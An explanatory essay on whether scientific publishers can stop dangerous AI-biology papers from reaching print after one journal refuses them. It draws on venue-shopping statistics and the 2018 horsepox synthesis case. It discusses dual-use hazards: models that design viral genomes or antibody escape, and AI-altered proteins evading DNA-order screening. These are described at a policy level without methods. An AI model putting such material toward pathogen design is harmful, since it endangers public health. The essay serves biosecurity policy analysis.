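# Can scientific publishers jointly stop dangerous AI-biology papers that one journal has refused?

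## What does a journal control when it refuses a paper?

Authors send a manuscript to a scientific journal, where an editor asks two or three researchers in the same field for written opinions (this is peer review) and then accepts the paper, asks for changes or refuses it. Most refusals concern quality or fit, such as thin evidence or a result too narrow for the journal's readers. Occasionally an editor refuses a sound paper for fear that it would help someone cause serious harm. This is a security refusal, and it binds only the journal that issues it.

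Work that raises this worry is usually called dual-use research of concern. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) uses the US National Institutes of Health definition, which covers life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply, with broad consequences for public health and safety. The standard example is a pair of 2011 experiments that made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between ferrets. Almost any biology has some second use, so the words "of concern" limit the term to a small part of the field.

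AI-biology models, which learn from biological data such as genomes or protein structures, fit this older category awkwardly because the research produces a tool as well as a finding. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, is an example. Its developers trained it on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, and it can predict the effect of a mutation and write new sequences. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that researchers trained the model further on thousands of genomes of bacteriophages (viruses that infect only bacteria) and had it design new ones; 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked. For safety, the developers had left the viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the original training data.

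Suppose a university group builds a similar model but keeps human viruses in the training data. Suppose also that the group writes a manuscript reporting that the model can propose changes to a viral genome that help the virus escape antibodies. Vaccine designers would want that result, but so might people who intend to cause harm.

### Text, data, code and weights

The group could release four things. The text describes how the model works and what it did. The data are the genomes and laboratory measurements used to train it. The code trains and runs the model, and the weights are the learned numbers that the trained model needs to work.

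Data, code, text and model weights each carry their own risk. Smith and Sandbrink point to experiments in which researchers mutate a virus thousands of times and record how each change affects immune evasion. The resulting data help with vaccine design but could also guide someone who wanted to make a more dangerous virus. They also cite openly shared code for a machine-learning method of engineering a gene that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics. In theory, anyone with a computer could use it to design improved versions of the gene. Text can be hazardous when it describes a protocol in enough detail to replace hands-on experience. Someone who has a model's weights avoids the cost of training it and can train it further on whatever the developers chose to leave out.

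Of these four, a journal can withhold the text, but only its own edition of it. The manuscript stays the authors' property, and the other three are usually hosted on sites that the journal does not run, such as GitHub for code or Hugging Face for weights. A journal can set conditions for publication, but these mostly encourage release. Springer Nature's *Our Code Policy* requires authors to state what new code exists and where to find it, and strongly encourages them to make it public. Peer reviewers may ask to see it. Authors who cannot share their code must explain the terms of access. The policy's example of a good reason for not sharing is the privacy of research participants. The example does not mention security, though the policy's wording leaves room for it.

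That room makes managed access possible, in which the paper appears openly while hazardous data, code or weights go only to vetted applicants. This idea predates AI-biology models. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) describes two papers on an apparently new botulinum toxin, against which no antitoxin seemed to work. The journal printed the text in 2014 but left out the genetic sequence at the authors' request. As a result, fewer laboratories could work on a countermeasure, and when others did obtain the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The restriction also depended on the authors' cooperation, because the journal could have refused their papers but could not have stopped them from posting the sequence themselves.

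### The manuscript before it reaches an editor

The group may well release its work before any journal sees it. Preprint servers post papers before peer review, after light screening or none. bioRxiv and medRxiv serve biology and medicine, while computer scientists usually use arXiv. Machine-learning researchers also publish in conference proceedings, the field's main form of publication. Neither route necessarily rules out journal publication later. Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under the ICMJE's *Overlapping Publications*, a journal may consider work that has appeared as a preprint, or that the authors have presented at a meeting but not published in full. The authors must tell the editor about any preprint.

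Evo 2 shows how much can be released before a journal makes its decision. Its developers released the model with a preprint in February 2025. *Nature* published the paper, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues' *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), online on 4 March 2026. The abstract lists the weights, the code for training and running the model, and the dataset as fully open. By that day, according to the Arc Institute, users had downloaded the model more than 88,000 times from GitHub and more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, and the dataset more than 48,000 times. Nobody is known to have refused Evo 2 on security grounds, but if *Nature* had, its refusal would not have recalled the copies already downloaded.

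Some developers never approach a journal. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told a 2025 workshop on computational biology that developers can release model weights, code and data at any stage and on virtually any platform, and that many who build these tools "don't care about publications" (National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025).

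So a journal has the most influence over a group that cares about publication and has not released any of its work. From here on, we assume the invented group is like this.

### Submission and screening

The group first has to choose a journal. Researchers informally rank biology journals in tiers, with *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* at the top, specialist titles below them, and large journals that will take any sound work at the bottom. The usual measure is the impact factor, roughly the average number of citations in a year to the articles a journal published in the previous two years. ICMJE complains that people widely misuse this figure to judge individual researchers for jobs, promotion, prizes and grants. Authors therefore have strong career reasons to start near the top and work down.

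ICMJE's rules bar authors from submitting the same manuscript to two journals at once, because both might claim the right to publish it and because two sets of editors and reviewers would unknowingly do the same work. Journals enforce this to some extent. The University of Queensland's *Understanding research ethics* warns authors that editors receive automatic alerts about possible duplicates. Researchers have also challenged the rule in court under US competition law. The rule applies only while the first journal is considering the manuscript. Once that journal refuses it, the authors may submit it to another.

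An editor at the first journal reads the manuscript and decides whether to send it out for review. According to ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, a journal need not send a paper to reviewers, need not follow their advice, and can reject it at any point before publication. Some publishers add their own policies for hazardous work. Springer, one of the largest, has a policy headed *Dual Use Research of Concern*, under which editors may take expert advice and may require a separate round of peer review to assess the risk of misuse. "Where the risk of misuse outweighs any potential benefit, publication is declined", the policy states. Springer expects this to happen "only very rarely" with a paper that is otherwise fit to publish, since openness also helps society to see threats and defend against them.

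The policy gives editors a test but no method for weighing the two sides, and experts can disagree sharply about the balance. At the National Academies workshop, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order, described the review of a study his company had done with Microsoft, which showed that AI tools could alter proteins enough to evade some of the software that screens DNA orders. Reviewers' opinions of the hazard ranged widely and tracked their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious had outsized influence, because information was removed from the paper until everyone was satisfied. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which builds protein models, said his company's outside experts had agreed fairly easily, perhaps because it had asked them to stick to concrete, immediate risks. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the verdict on the invented manuscript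 would depend partly on whom the editor asked.

### The refusal, and what the next editor learns

Suppose the editor offers to publish if the group puts the weights and the antibody results under managed access. The editor has the most leverage at this point, because the group wants the journal's name on its work and, as Lewis and colleagues note, universities seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers chose not to publish. If the group declines and the editor refuses the paper, the editor loses that leverage. The group loses that journal's prestige and readership but keeps its text, data, code and weights.

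The refusal also leaves almost no record that others can see. Under ICMJE's rules, editors must not tell anyone except the authors and reviewers that they received a manuscript, what the reviewers said about it or what became of it. Reviewers must destroy their copies, and best practice is for the journal to delete a rejected manuscript from its own system. This confidentiality is reasonable, since premature disclosure can let others take the authors' ideas. ICMJE accepts that an editor may have to break confidentiality over alleged dishonesty or fraud, but it makes no similar exception for a paper that is honest and dangerous. It also advises editors to reject papers quickly so that authors can submit to a different journal, which can help a dangerous paper reach another journal sooner.

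News of a refusal can still reach another journal in two ways. The first is within a publishing house. Springer Nature's *Demystifying the editorial process* explains that authors rejected by one Nature Portfolio journal can transfer the manuscript to another, along with its files and any referee reports, and that editors at the different journals talk to each other about where a paper might fit. But authors choose whether to transfer, and a group that wants to leave an awkward report behind can submit to a rival publisher instead. The second is through a reviewer. Few people have the expertise to judge a genome-design model, so the new editor may well approach someone who advised the first. The Committee on Publication Ethics, a body that advises editors, says in its *Ethical guidelines for peer reviewers* (2025) that such a reviewer should "review afresh", because the manuscript may have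 changed and the new journal may use different criteria. The reviewer can raise the same objection again, but the new editor decides how much weight to give it.

US research policy does not block a paper that a journal has refused, either. In July 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 rules on dual-use research with a ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the passage relevant to the invented group: purely computational research, even when it designs new biological agents, falls outside the ban unless an "entity of concern" is involved. The policy would apply if a proposal included plans to make such an agent in the laboratory. The government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping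 High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), adds that officials do not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research. Governments have stronger powers, such as secrecy classification and export control (the Dutch government tried export control on the bird flu work), but an editor's refusal does not trigger them.

### Resubmission and venue shopping

The group now sends its manuscript to a second journal, which is normal in itself. Ordinary rejected papers are commonly published elsewhere, and scientific publishing is organised on that assumption. A study too specialised for *Nature* may suit a virology journal, and a second set of reviewers may see merit that the first missed. Nobody expects authors to announce earlier rejections. Some editors welcome the old reviews, but sending them is voluntary.

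Venue shopping is the narrower practice of sending a refused paper to one outlet after another until one accepts it, without addressing the objection. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan and a founding member of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, said at the National Academies workshop that researchers get around restrictive policies this way. He took it as a reason to act much earlier, when scientists plan and fund their work. Other participants likewise noted that a journal can only accept or reject a paper, and that a paper one journal rejects may still appear in another.

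Whether resubmitting a refused paper counts as venue shopping depends on what the objection was and what the authors did about it. Moving to a more specialised journal fully answers the objection that a paper is too narrow, but changing journals does not address the objection that it is dangerous, because the same weights would reach the same public. The hypothetical group could meet the safety objection by accepting managed access, removing the antibody results, or showing the second editor the first one's concerns and asking for a fresh judgement. Submitting the manuscript unchanged without mentioning those concerns, in the hope that nobody asks, would be venue shopping.

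In practice the line is hard to see. The group may sincerely believe that the first editor was overcautious, and it may be right, since experts can disagree widely about such hazards. The second editor receives a manuscript that looks like any other new submission, and only the authors and people sworn to confidentiality know whether and how often it has been submitted before.

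## How often do rejected papers appear elsewhere?

According to the larger counts, more than half of rejected papers later appear elsewhere, and for very selective journals the share may be about four-fifths. These counts cover ordinary rejections, and nobody appears to have made a similar count for security refusals, so the figures are only a starting point.

### Rejections by journals

The largest count comes from physics. In *Geographical Disparities in Navigating Rejection in Scientific Publications*, Chen, Rider and colleagues (2025) obtained records from the Institute of Physics Publishing on 126,000 manuscripts submitted between 2018 and 2022 and rejected by 62 of its journals. They built a program to identify which later publications were the same work as a rejected manuscript, and checked it against information from the authors. They found that 59.3% of the manuscripts, or about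 75,000, were later published elsewhere. The true share could be somewhat higher, since the program may miss a manuscript whose title, abstract and authors have all changed.

After a rejection, authors in North America, Europe and Oceania were 6.7% more likely to publish the paper elsewhere than authors in Asia, Africa and Latin America whose papers reviewers had judged similarly. Those who succeeded published about 23 days sooner and changed their abstracts and co-author lists less. *Geographical disparities in navigating rejection in science* (Teplitskiy, Chen and Rider, 2025), another summary of the same project, gives 5.9% and 25 days, so the gap is modest on either estimate. The researchers suspect that it comes partly from differences in practical knowledge, such as how to read an editor's letter, how much to revise and where to submit next. Consistent with this, authors with more publications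 or with Western co-authors did better. A survey meant to test the idea found no clear difference between the two regional groups, but only 287 of 10,000 authors replied.

Biomedicine has many small studies of this question and no large one. Faggion and Menne collected 33 of them in *The fate of rejected manuscripts* and found that on average 54% of rejected manuscripts were later published, typically after 16 months. The rate varied widely between studies (the standard deviation is 19 percentage points), and the studies are not strong. None had registered its plan in advance, and only one reported that two people had extracted the data independently.

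Much of the variation probably depends on which journal rejected the paper. Kyle Siler, a sociologist, and colleagues followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals: *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. As Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014) reported, the journals rejected 946 of them, and 757 of those, or 80%, appeared in other journals. The rest either could not be found or had changed too much to recognise. The share was much lower for a specialist title, the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* traced only 183 of the 456 manuscripts that journal had rejected, and just 88 (19% of the 456) had reached another journal. Leading medical journals reject plenty of sound work because they have little space and want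 papers of broad interest, and many other medical journals can take that work, whereas a small interdisciplinary field has fewer alternatives.

Most papers can therefore get published eventually even when rejection rates are high. *Too many journals?* sets this out in a series of mathematical models, in which having more journals also raises the chance of eventual acceptance. Suppose every journal rejects 70% of what it receives and each decision is independent. A paper sent to one journal has a 30% chance of acceptance. If its authors are willing to try four, the chance is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, and with six it is 88%. Real decisions are not independent, because a badly flawed paper tends to look flawed everywhere, so the true chance is lower for weak papers and higher for strong ones.

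### Where the papers go

Rejected papers usually move to a slightly lower-ranked journal. The ecologist Vincent Calcagno and colleagues mapped these moves for biology in *Flows of Research Manuscripts Among Scientific Journals Reveal Hidden Submission Patterns* (2012). For nearly every article that 923 journals had published between 2006 and 2008, they emailed the corresponding author to ask whether another journal had rejected it first. According to McGill University's *Study of research-paper submissions sheds new light* (2012), they recovered the histories of more than 80,000 articles, 37% of the total. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, noted that authors generally went from the rejecting journal to one with a marginally lower impact factor. High-impact journals also published proportionally more papers that another journal had rejected. A paper refused by one leading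 journal can therefore still appear in another.

Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, found the same pattern in ecology. They gathered 10,580 usable manuscript histories from authors and found that 78% of rejected manuscripts went next to a journal with a lower impact factor. Papers with at least one rejection went to 2.42 journals on average and took 478 days to reach publication, close to the 16 months in biomedicine. Each rejection added about 234 days. A rejection therefore delays publication even when it does not prevent it, although the delay matters little if a preprint is already online.

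One number from the Calcagno survey is easy to misread. About 75% of the published articles had gone first to the journal that eventually published them. This does not mean that journals accept 75% of submissions, or that only a quarter of rejected papers survive. The survey began with published papers, so it contains nothing about manuscripts whose authors gave up. The same 75% could arise in very different worlds, as these invented figures for 1,000 manuscripts show:

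| First journal accepts | First journal rejects | Rejects published later | First submissions as a share of published papers | Share of rejects published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 700 | 100 | 75% | 14% |
| 600 | 400 | 200 | 75% | 50% |
| 750 | 250 | 250 | 75% | 100% |

Authors may also under-report their rejections, or be less likely to reply if they had one. Paine and Fox checked this for five journals and found that the rejection rates implied by authors' answers were only 58% to 71% of the actual rates. Like Calcagno's, their sample contains only papers that were eventually published. Both surveys are useful for seeing which way papers move between journals, but estimating the share of rejected papers that get published requires studies that start with the rejected papers.

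### Rejections by machine-learning conferences

The developers of an AI-biology model might submit to a machine-learning conference instead of a journal. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the programme of one of the largest, NeurIPS, in 2014. For *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they looked for the papers it had rejected by searching Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, for similar titles with the same contact author. They found 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers. Other conferences and journals had published 427 of these, 177 were only on arXiv, and 76 were PDFs with no venue attached.

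The most common destination was AAAI, a general AI conference, which took 72 papers. Its submission deadline fell six days after NeurIPS sent its decisions, which left time to fix the wording but hardly any to run new experiments.

Resubmitting a nearly unchanged paper to these conferences is reasonable because their decisions are inconsistent. In 2014, two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same 166 papers and disagreed on 43 of them. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. *Position* (2025), an essay that argues for a conference track for critiques of published work, describes a paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2024 and that won a best-paper award in 2025 at ICLR, another leading conference. The paper's senior author said that the key contributions had not changed significantly.

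Newer studies use ICLR because it makes its rejected submissions public, but they have not settled the rate. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, reports that 71.2% of 24,900 papers rejected between 2017 and 2025 never reappeared on arXiv or in any other indexed venue. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. Huang matched 27,843 of all 36,113 submissions to a record in Semantic Scholar, and ICLR had accepted only 11,213. Even if every accepted paper had a match, so did 16,630 of the rejected ones, or two-thirds. Many of those records may describe papers that never appeared outside ICLR's own website, but the 71.2% deserves little weight until someone resolves the discrepancy.

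*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) traced about 70% of rejected ICLR papers to a later record, which again is not the same as publication. Of 2,301 borderline papers rejected between 2019 and 2023, it recorded only 218 as published in another venue, excluding arXiv. That is under 10%, far below the 34% for NeurIPS, but incomplete venue records may account for some of the difference.

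The researchers also found that authors outside WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) republished faster than the others, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found in physics. These authors revised their papers more heavily and published them in lower-ranked venues. Western authors may therefore republish faster only in some fields, but other authors revised more in both studies.

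ICLR's openness also affects who submits there. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports that 28.4% of surveyed authors said they sometimes avoid conferences that publish rejected submissions and their reviews. More than half of this group mentioned fearing that later reviewers would see the rejection and mark the paper down. Authors who expect to need a second venue may therefore be less common at ICLR than elsewhere.

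### From ordinary rejections to security refusals

None of these studies reports security refusals separately. In Faggion and Menne's review, which had limited data, the most common reasons for rejection were lack of novelty, flawed methods and poor fit with the journal. If a few of the 126,000 physics submissions had raised security worries, whether they appeared elsewhere would not have visibly changed the 59.3% figure.

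A paper refused on security grounds would probably be easier to publish elsewhere than the average rejected paper. Many rejected papers are never published because they are weak and their authors know it or learn it from the reviews. A model that designs working viral genomes is worrying because it works, so the next editor would receive a strong, novel manuscript. Among the ordinary cases, the three medical journals are the closest parallel because they rejected much good work, including the 14 most cited articles in the whole set. If determined authors have a sound paper, 80% is probably a better first guess than 54% for the chance that it appears elsewhere.

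Other considerations lower the estimate. The next editor may see the same danger, and some authors will heed the warning and not publish. The studies of ordinary rejection didn't measure how often editors agree about hazards or how often authors change their minds, so they can't be used to work out how much lower the estimate should be.

These studies also track whether a rejected paper was published elsewhere, while a security editor wants to know whether the hazardous material was released. If the hypothetical group from the previous section accepted managed access at its second journal, a researcher tracing the paper would record a successful resubmission, even though the group had met the first editor's objection. If the group instead abandoned the paper and put the weights on Hugging Face, the researcher would record a paper that never appeared.

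Of the papers NeurIPS rejected, 34% were later published at other venues. That share measures academic success and leaves out the 177 papers that stayed on arXiv, but posting a dangerous paper there already discloses its full text. Including those 177 and another 76 found as PDFs elsewhere raises the share to 54%, and that covers only the papers Cortes and Lawrence could find. ICLR itself releases the text of rejected submissions after its decisions, so they are public whether or not they appear elsewhere.

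The closest evidence to security refusals comes from the ethics flags that ICLR reviewers can attach to submissions. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) tracked flagged papers across resubmissions and drew on interviews with their authors. While a decision was pending, authors had a reason to make concessions. After a rejection, the original reviewers lost that leverage, and new reviewers might not raise the same concern because reviewers differ so much in what they notice. Even large revisions to a manuscript did not necessarily mean that the ethics review had changed the direction of the research. The study recommends that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

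An ethics flag is much broader and milder than a security refusal, and a conference may reject a flagged paper for unrelated reasons. The study could also track only clear resubmissions, so it may have missed projects that authors dropped because of a flag. Projects dropped after security refusals are just as hard to find, and most of what is known about such refusals comes from individual cases, such as the 2018 paper on making horsepox virus from ordered DNA.

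## Have papers refused over misuse been published elsewhere?

At least one such paper has been published elsewhere. In January 2018, *PLOS ONE* published a paper on making horsepox virus from ordered DNA. Two other journals had turned it down, and at least one of them had raised biosecurity concerns. Smith and Sandbrink mention two looser parallels: a paper that a preprint server declined on public-health grounds, and a pair of toxin papers published without their most sensitive part. These cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and they are a skewed sample because of how they became known.

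### The horsepox paper

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a worldwide vaccination campaign wiped it out by 1980. Officially the virus survives in two laboratories, one American and one Russian, and most people alive today have no immunity to it. Horsepox virus does not threaten people, but it is closely related to smallpox virus, and until 2016 nobody had reported making any virus in their group from synthetic DNA. Critics feared that a method for making horsepox virus would help someone make smallpox virus.

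David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, did the work with his research associate Ryan Noyce. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company that wanted a safer smallpox vaccine, paid for it. Evans and Noyce had a live virus by the summer of 2016. That November, Evans described it to the World Health Organization (WHO) committee that oversees smallpox research, on which he had sat since 2001. According to NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018), the talk was a last-minute addition to the agenda. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford who was attending his first meeting, called the experiment "a unilateral act". Evans replied that he had disclosed a possible contract for such work to another WHO group in 2015. The WHO ended his membership in 2017, after he declared his relationship with Tonix and his work on a vaccine.

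The fact that such a virus could be recreated was therefore public well before the paper was, and a journal could only decline to print the methods. In August 2017 Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* quoted the WHO committee's summary, which stated that the work had not taken exceptional skill, much money or much time. Evans later conceded in Kushner's *A Pox on Us All* (*Wired*, 2019) that scientists make such work more accessible to others "simply by letting them know it can be done".

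The authors had commercial as well as academic reasons to publish. Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix and a co-author, told NPR that without a paper the company had no real way to communicate with investors and partners. If US regulators approved the vaccine, Tonix might also receive a voucher for faster review of another drug, which it could sell for perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. Infectious Disease News' *Horsepox virus creation, aimed at smallpox vaccine, stirs controversy* (2018) lists all three authors as co-inventors on a US patent application for synthetic poxviruses, which would have made the work public even if every journal had refused the paper.

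The authors did consider the risk. The university's lawyers checked that publication would break no law. Noyce and Evans (2018) report in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that they also had four Canadian federal agencies evaluate the manuscript, and that the advice guided the final version.

Two leading journals had rejected the manuscript by August 2017, Defense One reported, but it is less certain that both did so over security. According to NPR, at least one of them noted that the paper would raise biosecurity concerns. Gregory Koblentz, director of the biodefence programme at George Mason University, wrote in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* that the journals had refused "at least in part" over biosecurity. The editors may also have had ordinary objections, such as too little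 novelty or too much extra work for them, and it is unclear from either account how much these counted. If an editor would have rejected the paper anyway, the case belongs with the ordinary rejections in the previous section, more than half of which are also eventually published.

*PLOS ONE* sent the manuscript to its publisher's standing committee on dual-use research. The chair, Grant McFadden, was a poxvirus expert at Arizona State University who also sat on the WHO smallpox committee and knew Evans well. He and about six colleagues discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks. They did not seek further advice from outside security experts because they felt they had enough expertise among themselves. They unanimously concluded that the benefits of publication, especially for vaccines, outweighed the risks. They thought the study used methods already known from synthesizing other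 viruses and gave no new information "specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus".

By then others had heard about the paper, and several people wrote to urge the journal not to publish it, including Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Another letter asked why the journal could not withhold some details long enough for a wider discussion. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who also tried to stop publication, thought this was a very reasonable question. Ron Atlas, a member of the PLOS committee, told NPR that he saw the letters only a few days before publication, but doubted they would have changed his opinion. The journal published the paper, with detailed methods, on 19 January 2018.

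The authors kept the methods that had worried people, but they openly described the work as dual-use research in the paper, and the last journal reviewed the risk of misuse separately. The paper was published because a second group of experts judged the same hazard differently, so this was not quite venue shopping. A rule requiring authors to disclose earlier refusals might not have changed the outcome.

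### Was the second journal wrong?

The move to a new journal corrected an overcautious decision if the PLOS committee judged correctly, but otherwise it let a single publisher undo the restraint of two others. *PLOS Pathogens*, a sister journal, published four opinions on the case in October 2018. Coyne (2018), in *Horsepox*, introduced them as an attempt to present both sides.

Much of the dispute is about whether the paper contained anything new. Volker Thiel, the academic editor who had handled it for *PLOS ONE*, argued in *Synthetic viruses* (Thiel, 2018) that other scientists had already reported every step, some decades earlier, so the paper did not much change the chance that somebody would bring smallpox back. Noyce and Evans likewise wrote that many talented scientists can get what they need from published work without a blueprint.

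Koblentz thought this was misleading. The committee had compared the work with the synthesis of polio and influenza viruses, which have far smaller genomes, and he pointed out in Pandora Report that the Alberta group had to overcome obstacles the earlier projects had not faced. He also objected to the word "specifically". Evans had told the WHO that the experiment was a stark demonstration that the same could be done with smallpox. Endy told NPR that the paper contained things he would not have known how to do, but he declined to draw attention to particular passages.

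Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, wrote that it was ill-advised to set out the full details in one manuscript, even if the technical advance was minor. Thiel looked at whether each step was already public, while Inglesby was concerned with how much work a reader saves by finding all the steps together and shown to succeed. Both can be correct, but the saved work matters more for a security decision.

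How much work the paper saves depends on the reader. Evans said in CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy* that "it doesn't take a rocket scientist to produce a pox virus", but he and Noyce also stressed that the job needs advanced training, inside knowledge and facilities that few people have. Both statements can be true if the work is manageable for poxvirus specialists and hard for everyone else. In that case, the paper would be most worrying in the hands of skilled biologists from neighbouring fields. Endy is one, and he said he had learned something from it.

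Outside analysts also disagree on this. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, in *Policy Case Study*, judged that the figures of six months and $100,000 leave out years of earlier work in the Evans laboratory, and that only well-resourced groups with poxvirus experience might be able to repeat it. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, agreed that the paper was not a recipe for smallpox and would mainly help experienced people, who would still have to do further research. By contrast, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a 2026 history of the rules for checking DNA orders, describes the protocol as within the ability of many molecular biologists. Since specialists still disagree years later, two editors with only weeks to decide can easily reach opposite verdicts.

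There was a similar split over the benefits. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, broke the case for the vaccine into four assumptions, all of which had to hold:

- the modern vaccine descends directly from horsepox virus;
- horsepox virus would be safer than its descendant;
- existing vaccines are not safe enough;
- there is real demand for a new one.

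He doubted all of them. Newer vaccines already avoided the heart complications seen with older ones, and the US government had signed a contract for up to 132 million more doses of one of the newer vaccines. DiEuliis and Gronvall thought he was too confident, since stockpiles expire and governments sometimes replace them with newer technology. They also listed other possible uses, including cancer treatment and vaccines against related diseases such as monkeypox.

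NPR then found that the experiment might have been unnecessary. The paper described the only known specimen of natural horsepox virus as unavailable, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) held a sample, and Evans acknowledged that the agency would have supplied it for research. He had worried that a forgotten restriction on the sample might later stop Tonix from selling a vaccine. Lederman said he had not known about the sample until 2017 and would not have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had known earlier.

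For a journal deciding whether to publish, though, the benefits of the experiment itself are mostly irrelevant. The virus was already in a freezer in Edmonton, and Tonix could develop a vaccine from it whether or not Evans's methods were published. Inglesby made this point in a sentence, and it weakens the committee's reasoning more than the long dispute over vaccine markets does. The committee needed to ask what the world would gain from publishing the methods. Other laboratories could check the result and build similar viruses for cancer research, and Lederman wanted something to show investors, but these benefits are smaller than a new smallpox vaccine.

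Evans also argued that a demonstration would force people to act. He told Kushner that nothing would happen while people were still debating whether it could be done. After publication, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the US government and DNA-synthesis companies began to consider how to strengthen the screening of orders. Inglesby rejected this kind of argument because it would justify almost any dangerous experiment as proof that the danger exists. Evans's argument also supports announcing the result more than printing the methods, and he had already announced the result to the WHO.

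The critics have the better case on procedure. Arturo Casadevall, editor-in-chief of the journal *mBio*, told NPR that editors who know the science cannot evaluate how others might misapply it, and he wanted a national board they could turn to. PLOS published its committee's conclusion but not its deliberations, so outsiders cannot tell how the members weighed the risk. NTI's *Risky Business*, a statement from a non-profit that works on the threat from weapons of mass destruction, criticized the lack of a clear or routine process for considering the risks before publication. That is slightly unfair to PLOS, which had its own process, though it bound nobody else. Inglesby concluded that several journals might refuse a paper over such concerns and "it only requires one willing publication to publish it". He wanted oversight before an experiment starts.

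Noyce and Evans preferred to control materials. Possessing the smallpox virus is a crime in Canada, and the WHO recommends that nobody outside the two official laboratories hold more than a fifth of its genome. If these controls worked perfectly, the published methods would matter little. But Noyce and Evans warned that DNA synthesis was becoming cheap and that biologists could now buy equipment to do more of it themselves, which makes the materials harder to control.

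### A preprint and two toxin papers

Smith and Sandbrink know of at least one paper, which they do not name, that bioRxiv declined over public health concerns and that later appeared on arXiv. The example comes from a *Nature* news report of May 2020. By then bioRxiv and medRxiv had posted nearly 3,000 studies on the coronavirus, according to infoDOCKET's *How Swamped Preprint Servers are Blocking Bad Coronavirus Research* (2020). Caixin's *Preprint Platforms Tighten Rules to Deter Bad Coronavirus Research* (2020) reports that the two servers had become stricter after some papers reached speculative or outlandish conclusions. So bioRxiv was probably worried that the public would act on false claims, whereas a journal that refuses a paper on security grounds is worried that someone will misuse accurate information.

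The example still shows that a refusal by one server may do an author little harm. A paper in a lesser journal brings less prestige, but Smith and Sandbrink note that authors have little reason to prefer one preprint server to another. They suggest that arXiv might accept data or models that bioRxiv or medRxiv had rejected on security grounds, but they give no example. None of the horsepox, coronavirus and toxin cases involved an AI-biology model refused over misuse, so applying their lessons to such models is extrapolation.

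Editors, authors and branches of the US government consulted one another before the two botulinum toxin papers described earlier appeared without the hazardous genetic sequence. The authors themselves wanted the sequence left out, so they had no reason to try another journal.

That arrangement let the original authors control the toxin's sequence only until other laboratories had the organism. The contrary findings on antitoxins also weakened the main reason for withholding the sequence, which was that doctors would have no treatment. Leaving it out of the paper had delayed access to it, but had probably also delayed the correction about antitoxins.

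*PLOS ONE* could have tried something similar, since one of the letters asked for such a delay, but it would have been harder. A paper on a toxin makes sense without the sequence, whereas the horsepox paper was largely about its method. Like the toxin authors, the hypothetical group in the first section could hold back the sensitive material, putting its weights and antibody results behind managed access while still describing what the model did. But the group would have to agree, and the horsepox case suggests that authors with a sponsor and a patent application may prefer to look for another journal.

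### The refusals nobody hears about

The known cases of refused papers are weighted towards those in which refusal failed. A refused paper that never appears leaves no public trace, since its authors seldom advertise the refusal and the editors must keep it confidential. If a paper does appear and alarms people, reporters ask where else the authors sent it. The 2018 horsepox story therefore doesn't prove that refusing a dangerous paper achieves nothing.

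Some invented numbers show how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose journals have refused 100 papers over misuse, and 20 of them later appeared elsewhere. Suppose also that the public learns of the refusal in a quarter of the cases where the paper appeared, but in only one in 80 of the cases where it did not. Then outsiders know of five papers that got out and one that stayed unpublished. They would conclude that 83% of refused papers appear elsewhere, when the true figure is 20%. More generally, if *p* is the true share and *a* and *b* are the chances of hearing about a refusal when the paper did and did not appear, the share among known cases is

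*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If *b* is zero, this equals 100% for any *p* above zero, so the known cases would be no help in estimating the rate.

In the same example, 15 of the 20 refused papers that were published elsewhere came out without anyone learning of the refusal. Known cases can therefore overstate the share of refused papers that are published elsewhere while understating their number. The short list of known cases is not evidence that this rarely happens.

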